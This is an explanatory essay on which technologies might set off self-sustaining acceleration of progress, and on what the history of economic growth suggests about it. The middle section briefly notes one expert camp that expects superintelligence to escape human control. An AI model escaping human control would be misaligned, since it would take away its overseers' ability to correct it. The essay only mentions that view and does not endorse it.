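The most plausible feedback would come through new materials and drugs. The evidence for it is estimates for machines that don't exist yet, and each calculation is a small part of the work. The 23.6-hour run that Kroell and colleagues estimate would give one energy for one arrangement of atoms. Studying a reaction requires comparing many arrangements, and a thousand would occupy the machine for 2.7 years. Chemists then have to make the substance, and a drug has to go through trials. If perfect simulation removed a quarter of the time that materials research takes, the field's annual output would rise by a third, but only once.

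Better materials might also lead to better chips, including better qubits, which would give quantum computing its own feedback loop. There is little sign of this yet. Each round of the loop would be slow, because a new material would need years of work before a factory could use it. Better transistors would also speed up the ordinary computers that quantum computers have to beat, which would raise the break-even point.

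Of the ways quantum computers could accelerate technological progress, faster AI training would have the largest effect, because it would strengthen a feedback loop that may already be close to sustaining itself. It is also the least likely to work. Babbush and colleagues observe that the best-proven quantum gains in machine learning are either large but limited to contrived cases, or broad but small. A quantum method can solve certain systems of n equations in about log n steps, but loading n arbitrary numbers into the machine takes n steps. Large language models train on more than ten trillion words, which would take over 60 years to load at one word per quantum step of a fifth of a millisecond.

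Some apparent gains have also disappeared. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any method then known for ordinary computers. Two years later Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers that removed the exponential advantage.

Hardly anyone has argued in detail that quantum computers would cause runaway progress by themselves. The best case for their importance is that they could relieve a bottleneck in a feedback loop driven by another technology. Chemistry and materials science depend on slow experiments, largely because the equations are too hard to solve. If quantum computers could solve them, calculations would replace some of those experiments, and AI researchers that think quickly would spend less time waiting for laboratory results. Quantum computers would need to handle only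 a small share of molecules, because an AI model trained on a few thousand very accurate results could predict millions of others with far less computation. In 2023 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said the company's goal was to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, using both AI and quantum computing.

Some theory supports this hope. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) explains that finding the lowest-energy state of a quantum system is probably hard even for a quantum computer. But quantum computers can efficiently cool the system to a local minimum, where no small change lowers its energy, and ordinary computers can't unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Real materials cool in a similar way, so finding a local minimum may be closer to what chemists need.

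But the proof shows only that some systems are out of reach for ordinary computers. It doesn't show that useful molecules are among them, and Koh and colleagues' prices suggest that many aren't. An AI model can also learn from ordinary calculations, which are already cheap for most molecules. Even the tenfold faster pace that Nadella is aiming for in two fields would not sustain itself unless the discoveries also sped up the next improvement in computers or AI.

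## Why do many forecasters put AI first, and who disagrees?

Most people who now expect runaway progress think AI will start it. Quantum computers are likely to be most useful as tools for AI-driven research, and brain mapping and brain implants already depend on AI software. The case for AI rests on four advantages, but none of them is conclusive.

Developers can copy software immediately, whereas each gifted child or new implant adds only one better researcher. But the copies need chips to run on, and they have the same blind spots.

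Each round of AI improvement is also short. Someone conceived in early 2027 would finish a doctorate in about 2055. By then, an industry that trained a new generation of AI models every six months would have trained 56 generations. If each one made research 10% more productive, research would end up about 200 times as productive. Sustaining 10% gains for 28 years would be hard, though, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. Chip designers managed a comparable run only by hiring more and more people.

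AI also gets far more money than brain emulation, which has only a few hundred specialists. This helps AI arrive first, but it's weak evidence that AI is the easiest route, since investors may prefer it because it already has products to sell. A tenth of what one of the largest technology companies spends on equipment would transform brain scanning.

Finally, AI can speed up work on the other candidate technologies, which makes it hard for any of them to overtake it. Enhancing human intelligence could also speed up work on AI, since smarter people would do better computer science, but those people haven't been born yet.

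### What AI has done for biology and brain mapping

The best-known case is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Over about fifty years, biologists had worked out some 190,000 protein structures by experiment, often taking months or years on each. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

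AlphaFold 2 increased the supply of protein structures a thousandfold, though its predictions vary in quality. Its effect on research was much smaller. An Innovation Growth Lab analysis that DeepMind publicised in 2025 found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. That figure may overstate the effect, because the laboratories that adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

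In neuroscience, the clearest gain is the tenfold fall in errors when software traces neurons through brain images. If checking time fell in proportion, the 44 person-years spent checking the male fruit fly map would shrink to about four and a half, but technicians would still have to slice and photograph the brain.

Neither advance has made AI noticeably better at AI research, so although AI is speeding up parts of biology, these gains don't yet form a feedback loop.

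### Should smarter people come first?

Vinge expected amplifying human minds to be easier than building AI. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of his essay, Vinge (1993) suggested projects including chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers.

Chess players later tried Vinge's approach of teaming people with computers. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. But chess programs kept improving, and within about fifteen years a human partner added little.

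Some advocates prefer enhancement because they think it is safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, wants the world to stop building more powerful AI and to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can work out how to make AI safe. He is arguing that enhancement *should* come first, which is no reason to expect that it will unless governments halt AI development, possibly for decades.

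Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but he couldn't show that it would. He feared that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He argued that evolution has made people treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

Robin Hanson doubts that enhancement would continue for long once people had used up the easy gains. Commenting on Vinge's essay in 1998, he imagined an engineer who repeatedly works to make herself 1% smarter. If the task never gets harder, she finishes each round sooner than the last, and her intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so further years of schooling eventually add less. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers made engineers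 "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because chip design became harder too.

Embryo selection fits this pattern, since choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. A new method, such as iterated selection, might start another run of easy gains. But Hanson's reasoning amounts to saying that loop strength is usually below 1, which could be true of AI as well as human brains. In a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008 and later became a book, Hanson argued that bursts in which tools improve one another usually run out. He thought that no more than three such bursts had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

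A post on Econlib about that debate adds that people with high IQs don't get any smarter over time, even if they spend their careers studying intelligence. This is weaker evidence about AI than about people, because AI companies train new models every few months, while nobody can retrain an adult brain from scratch.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Supporters of brain emulation instead put it first, arguing that it needs no theory of intelligence and that the brain it would copy is known to work. If AI had needed such a theory, emulation might well have come first.

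Brain emulation wouldn't require a theory of how intelligence works, but it has lost much of that advantage because developers now train large neural networks without fully understanding how the results work. Emulation also has to succeed almost completely before it produces a useful worker, whereas developers can already make money from a mediocre AI model. And what neuroscientists learn while working on emulation could help others build brain-like AI sooner.

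Some people would still like emulation to come first. *Superintelligence 27*, another session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, lists two reasons: emulations might inherit human values, and they might bring a slower, more controllable transition. It also lists the objections that copying someone's values might require a more faithful scan than copying their job skills, that humans are often not very nice, and that a slower transition would make competition between several powers more likely.

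Emulation might not remove the danger from AI, because a second transition, from emulations to AI, could follow. According to the session's summary, that transition should be less explosive, since the emulations would already be numerous and fast.

### Do several routes make a runaway more likely?

Vinge treated the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason to expect it, and so did Bostrom, according to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20% chance of success. If they are fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is only 20%.

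The truth is probably in between. Suppose all five routes need computing to keep getting much cheaper, which has a 50% chance of happening, and that if it does, each route has an independent 40% chance of success. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46%.

Computing is a realistic example of a requirement that the routes share. In one version of his essay, Vinge adds that even the biological route depends on better hardware, though indirectly. Geneticists need computers to find the variants that matter, and brain mappers need them to trace neurons. AI's ability to help the other routes doesn't make them independent, because that help disappears if AI stalls.

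Some obstacles do affect only one route. A ban on editing embryos, for example, wouldn't stop anyone from building a data centre. So having several routes is some reason to expect that superhuman intelligence will arrive eventually.

The argument for putting AI first is a much weaker argument for expecting a runaway. If ideas generally get harder to find faster than better researchers can make up for, every route could produce superhuman intelligence without causing self-sustaining acceleration. The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an AI intelligence explosion, including Bostrom's version, rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't supported well enough.

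### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known recent case against a runaway in their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI's effects will arrive gradually even if its abilities grow quickly. They don't expect AI to stop improving, and they compare its importance to that of electricity.

They divide the path from a better AI method to its effects on society into four stages:

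1. Researchers improve the methods and models.
2. Companies turn the models into useful products.
3. People learn to use the products and change how they work.
4. Organisations, laws and institutions adapt.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but driverless cars took over two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement wouldn't remove such limits, because the limits lie outside the AI system. For example, a model can't make a drug trial finish sooner by redesigning itself.

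The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman, disagrees. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most eager users will set the pace, and that the most important of these are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products. The reply also denies that learning to drive has to take decades. Teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice, so the limit comes from how much data today's AI needs, and that amount could fall.

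The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also note that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after the first ones came out.

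The AI Futures Project has the better argument about the research loop inside an AI company. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that slow adoption is not holding that loop back. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case about medicine, factories and government, where people other than AI developers decide how fast things change. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology.

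In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a broadly normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The term means systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn through slow feedback from the real world. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

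Both camps in the statement predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that prediction already looks wrong. Within a year, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and found the quantum attack on lattices. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these are results in mathematics, which needs no experiments, but even the faster camp did not expect them so soon. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

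Many others also expect something less than a runaway. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power, another expects it to escape human control, and the third expects AI to take over many or even most human tasks without fundamentally changing civilisation. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely. That survey predates the present generation of AI, so opinions may have changed a lot.

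### When forecasters expect each candidate

The most careful recent forecast comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports their answers from April and May. The panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened. A commercially available system would count as AGI if it met two conditions:

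- It outperforms 90th-percentile human professionals, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

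These dates assume that the technology arrives, but they are often quoted without that condition. With an 80% chance that it arrives this century, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is only 40%. By the same rough calculation, the experts' overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The panel may be too cautious about the near future. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. But passing a software test is much easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job.

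The panel also forecast AI's impact by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make. This was the single most likely outcome, but the experts gave another 35% chance that the impact would be comparable to agriculture or even to the rise of humans.

The *AI 2027* group expects strong AGI sooner. In the joint statement, their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than the dates they gave when they published the scenario. More recently, every forecaster in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The *AI 2027* group also moved its dates slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

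For the other candidates, the available dates mostly concern a single component:

| Milestone | Forecast by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Strong AGI | *AI 2027* authors | 2030–2035 |
| First birth from an egg or sperm grown from stem cells | Metaculus users | about 2033 |
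| Human brain emulation, if moderate detail is enough | Sandberg and Bostrom, in 2008 | before 2050 |
| Quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit number | Company road maps | 2028–2034 |

The rows don't show which technology will speed up research first. A quantum computer that breaks codes in 2030 might do nothing for research, and a child born in 2033 from an egg made from stem cells wouldn't finish a doctorate until about 2060. Brain emulation is the only non-AI entry that could supply researchers as soon as it arrived, and its date comes from a 2008 roadmap that assumed neuroscience would keep up with computers.

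## Which technologies have sped up growth in the past?

A forecast can be right about when a technology will arrive without showing whether growth will speed up afterwards. World growth has accelerated enormously before, so the historical record gives some idea of what an acceleration requires.

For the distant past, the best guide is population. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so better tools and crops mostly led to more people, not richer ones, and population grew roughly in step with output. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives estimates going back a million years, which imply these doubling times:

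| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1800–1850 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 34 years |

Output has grown faster than population since industrialisation, because incomes have risen too. World output has doubled every 15 to 25 years since 1950.

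### Hanson's growth modes

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped from one steady rate to another. The best-known model of the jumps comes from Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. He fitted a series of exponential curves to two million years of estimated world output. Each curve is a "growth mode" with its own constant doubling time. He combined the curves in two ways:

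| Mode | Doubling time, curves added | Largest from | Doubling time, modes interact | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Simply adding the curves requires an extra mode around 1730 that has no obvious meaning and seems only to smooth out the Industrial Revolution. Hanson prefers a version in which neighbouring modes can replace or help each other. Farming mostly replaced hunting because both needed the same land and labour, so that change was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming. The change to industry was therefore gradual.

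A growth mode is much broader than any one technology. Hanson notes that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, but nearly all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing process reorganises everything else, and the whole economy begins to grow at its pace. Hanson tentatively suggests that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists did this in the industrial era. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, while world output in 1750 took around a century to double.

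In Hanson's preferred estimates, growth sped up about 150-fold in the shift from the slow evolution of larger animal brains to hunting, 250-fold with farming and 145-fold with industry. If the next jump is the same size as one of these, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This is one basis for his forecast that an economy of brain emulations would double monthly or faster.

That range is much too narrow. The version that adds the curves fits history almost as well as Hanson's preferred version, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and it puts the next doubling time between about 20 days and four years. Hanson also fitted both versions to data from before 1900 and compared their forecasts with the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. Adding the curves predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold.

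Recent growth is another problem for the preferred version. In 2020, when industry's contribution should have equalled farming's, the formula implies world growth of about 5.7% a year. Actual growth in the 2010s was between 3% and 4%.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer explains the acceleration without separate modes, using two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate. The second is that technology limits population, because whenever output rises people have more children until income per person is back at subsistence. Together they give:

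population growth rate = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

Here p is the population, g is how inventive each person is, and α is the elasticity of output with respect to population on a fixed amount of land. Since g and α are constants, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

This simple model fits the data surprisingly well. Between 1500 and 1960 the world's population rose 7.1-fold, from 425 million to 3 billion, and its growth rate rose 8.1-fold, from 0.25% to 2% a year. The Black Death, the Mongol conquests and the collapse of China's Ming dynasty caused big interruptions in population growth.

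Taken literally, the equation predicts an infinite population at a finite date. Kremer avoids this by assuming that people eventually have fewer children as they get richer. In 1980, when there were 4.45 billion people, growth proportional to population would have been about 3% a year, but actual growth had fallen to 1.8%. In the earlier feedback loop, more people produced more ideas, new ideas increased the food supply, and more food led to more people, but that last step stopped holding. Machines that did research could restore the loop, because a richer economy would build more of them.

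Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's model |
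|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population made no difference, the four surviving regions would have had a one-in-24 chance of ranking in order of size.

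But the model's population density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the real one, and four or five regions are too few to rule out other advantages of a large landmass. For example, more land brings more useful species as well as more inventors. Jared Diamond points out in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that 13 of the 14 large mammals that people domesticated in ancient times came from the Old World.

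### How reliable is the ancient record?

Hanson's figures for world output come mainly from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who calculated ancient output from very rough estimates of population. Hanson's doubling time for hunters depends almost entirely on two of these estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and 4 million in 10,000 BC. That is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. If the starting population was really 100,000, the doubling time would be about 370,000 years.

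Kremer replies that early population estimates may be wrong by a large proportion, but that growth at the time was certainly tiny. He repeated his analysis with three other sets of population figures, and in each, an extra billion people was associated with growth 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points higher. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used DeLong's data in *Historical economic growth trends* and also found that its overall conclusions don't seem sensitive to the figures from before 10,000 BC. So growth almost certainly accelerated over the long run, but the data are too poor to show whether it did so smoothly or in steps.

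Historians also disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, the step that matters most. Robert Allen argues that Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so machines that used coal to replace workers paid for themselves there first. Joel Mokyr gives more weight to a culture in which scientists and craftsmen shared useful knowledge. Others emphasise secure property rights. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain in 1800, so population alone can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Kremer answers that inventions spread between connected countries, so world population is what matters. He concedes that something may also have made each person more inventive around then. His statistical tests find a break in 1800 only when he leaves out data from after 1960.

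If Kremer is right, growth accelerates whenever more output leads to more researchers. If Allen or Mokyr is right, the largest acceleration on record needed special circumstances, so it doesn't imply that another is due. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that people who trust none of the theories should still allow some chance of explosive growth, because growth has sped up so much before. It also acknowledges that growth has been roughly constant since 1900, a period that includes electrification and the whole history of computers.

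### Steam, electricity and computers

Better data let economists estimate how much particular technologies added to growth. They multiply how fast a technology improves by its share of the economy, then add the effect of giving workers more of the equipment. If engines account for 2% of all costs and become 5% cheaper each year, the direct gain is only 0.1% a year. A technology therefore has to improve quickly and make up a large share of the economy before it affects national growth much.

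| Technology | Starting point | Period of greatest effect | Added to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | about 0.4 percentage points |
| Electricity (US) | First power stations, 1882 | 1919–1929 | roughly 0.6 points |
| Computers (US) | First commercial machines, 1951 | 1995–2004 | about 1.5 points |

The steam figure comes from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to growth before 1830. Early engines burned so much coal that in 1800 British industry still got over three times as much power from water as from steam. The big gains came about eighty years after Watt's patent, with railways and with high-pressure engines, which needed much less fuel.

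Electric motors were quicker, but factories still took about forty years to benefit from them. Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. Many first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved little. The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest.

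That required a new building, and the old ones still worked. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity growth then rose by five percentage points. David attributed about half of that rise, or about 2.5 points, to the spread of motors. Multiplying this by manufacturing's share of the economy, roughly a quarter, gives the 0.6 in the table.

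David was also thinking of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's comparison suggested that productivity growth would revive, and it did in the mid-1990s. According to *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013), output per hour in American business grew by about 1.6% a year from 1974 to 1995 and 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed to 1.6% again. Information technology contributed about 0.8 percentage points of the annual growth in the first period, 1.5 in the second and 0.6 in the third.

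Computers were already contributing to productivity growth when Solow made his remark, but growth from other sources had slowed. From the late 1940s to 1973, output per hour had grown by nearly 3% a year, with computers contributing hardly anything.

Delays of forty to eighty years may not apply to AI, which needs no new wiring in most offices and spread to a billion people within a few years. But the factories David studied had motors long before the gains came. A company that gives every employee an AI model but keeps its old procedures may be making the same mistake as the factory owners who only replaced the engine.

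### Why growth stayed near 2%

American income per person grew at about 2% a year through all of this, partly because new technologies arrived as older ones faded. Each technology added to growth for a few decades, then added less as people used up its best applications, and by then another was arriving.

In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Charles Jones attributed about 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to people spending longer in education and a rising share of workers doing research. Because ideas were getting harder to find, these increases kept growth steady but didn't speed it up. Neither trend can continue forever, since people can't spend their whole lives at school and not everyone can be a researcher.

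Growth eventually slowed, from about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to 1% from 2000 to 2016, according to Dietrich Vollrath's *Fully Grown* (2020). He attributes roughly two thirds of the fall to slower growth in the number of workers per person and in their education, as families became smaller and the population aged. He attributes a smaller part to the shift of spending towards services, where productivity rises slowly. By his account, growth would have slowed even if inventors had remained as productive as before.

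David Roodman, whose statistical model of growth builds on Kremer's, writes for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns gave way to bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He doesn't claim to know whether the present one will too.

### DNA sequencing

The cost of reading a person's DNA has fallen faster than the cost of computing, without any visible effect on the growth rate of the economy. Producing the first human genome sequence, which scientists finished in 2003, cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The institute has tracked the cost of further genomes at its own centres since 2001. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, give the full series, which has three phases:

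| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001–October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007–January 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,666 | 5 months |
| January 2012–May 2022 | $7,666 | $525 | 32 months |

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 180,000-fold in under 21 years. At the pace of Moore's law, a genome would have cost $78,229 in 2022. The steep middle phase of the fall began when sequencing centres switched to machines that read vast numbers of short DNA fragments at once. Costs also fell partly because the centres could compare the fragments with a finished human genome, which made every later genome easier to assemble.

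In the decade after 2012, the cost of sequencing a genome fell more slowly than Moore's law. If the 2007–2012 trend had continued, a genome would have cost about $2.50 by the start of 2017. Costs may now be falling faster again. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced a product for "the $60 genome". The price is the company's own claim, and NHGRI warns that companies differ in which costs they count.

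Sequencing has changed biology. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand report that researchers have linked more than 70,000 genetic variants to human traits, and polygenic scores for embryos would not exist without cheap DNA data. The effect on medicine has been much smaller than 180,000-fold. The US Food and Drug Administration approved an average of about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 43 a year from 2013 to 2022, and sequencing accounts for only part of that increase.

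One reason is that reading DNA is only the first step. NHGRI's figures leave out most of the work of analysing the sequence and interpreting the results. Biologists then have to find out what a variant does, and doctors have to test any treatment on patients. Sequencing is also a tiny industry. If the world spends $10 billion a year on it, about 0.01% of world output, halving the price saves 0.005% of output.

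Gene sequencing also lacks much of a feedback loop, because better knowledge of human genes hardly helps anyone build a better sequencing machine. The improvements came from chemistry, optics and computing. Sequencing is a good example of Hanson's fast-growing process that never reorganises the economy around it.

### Sudden jumps

A technology might also accelerate progress by arriving far ahead of schedule. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such cases and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure stands at 600, has been rising by two a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

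Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century further ahead than its previous pace would have put it, and another 53 caused smaller or less certain jumps. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump of more than a century.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
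| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
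| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Their data are patchy, and they had to judge whether each earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to count as a jump. Katja Grace, who reported the group's results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), would be surprised if corrections changed the list of ten by more than three.

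Few of these events mattered much to the economy. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. Many inventions that had a large effect on daily life caused no clear jump. Deaths from syphilis were already falling before penicillin could have made much difference. Printing sped up the growth of book production, which doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but it caused no single jump that stands out from the noise.

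Some sudden jumps happen when steady progress crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to get across. When one did in 1919, the record reflected all those years of improvement at once. AI could cause a similar surprise if it improved steadily at research but wasn't useful on its own until it gained the last missing skill. But anyone tracking the range and speed of aircraft could have seen the record coming, and the same might be true of AI.

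The size of British warships grew along a curve with a singularity in the late 1860s, when it would have reached infinitely large ships. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship, appeared roughly a decade before that date, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Even if it holds, the faster pace may not last. Egyptian builders went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to a 146.5-metre pyramid in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

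## How can a predicted acceleration be tested against historical data?

Between the Pyramid of Djoser and the Great Pyramid, record heights rose by about 0.9% a year. Had that rate continued for another century, the tallest pyramid would have been more than 300 metres high. A forecast of acceleration extends a trend that already curves upwards, so a small error about the past can lead to a very large error about the future. Forecasters have tried to guard against this with long-run curves, economic warning signs, tests on single technologies and charts of milestones.

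### One curve for all of history

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula gives an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, explains that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The day has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive.

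| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the formula matched the actual population until the 1990s. But the growth rate had peaked in 1968, and by 1980 it was already below what the formula required, even though the population was still larger than predicted. Checking growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the problem more than a decade earlier.

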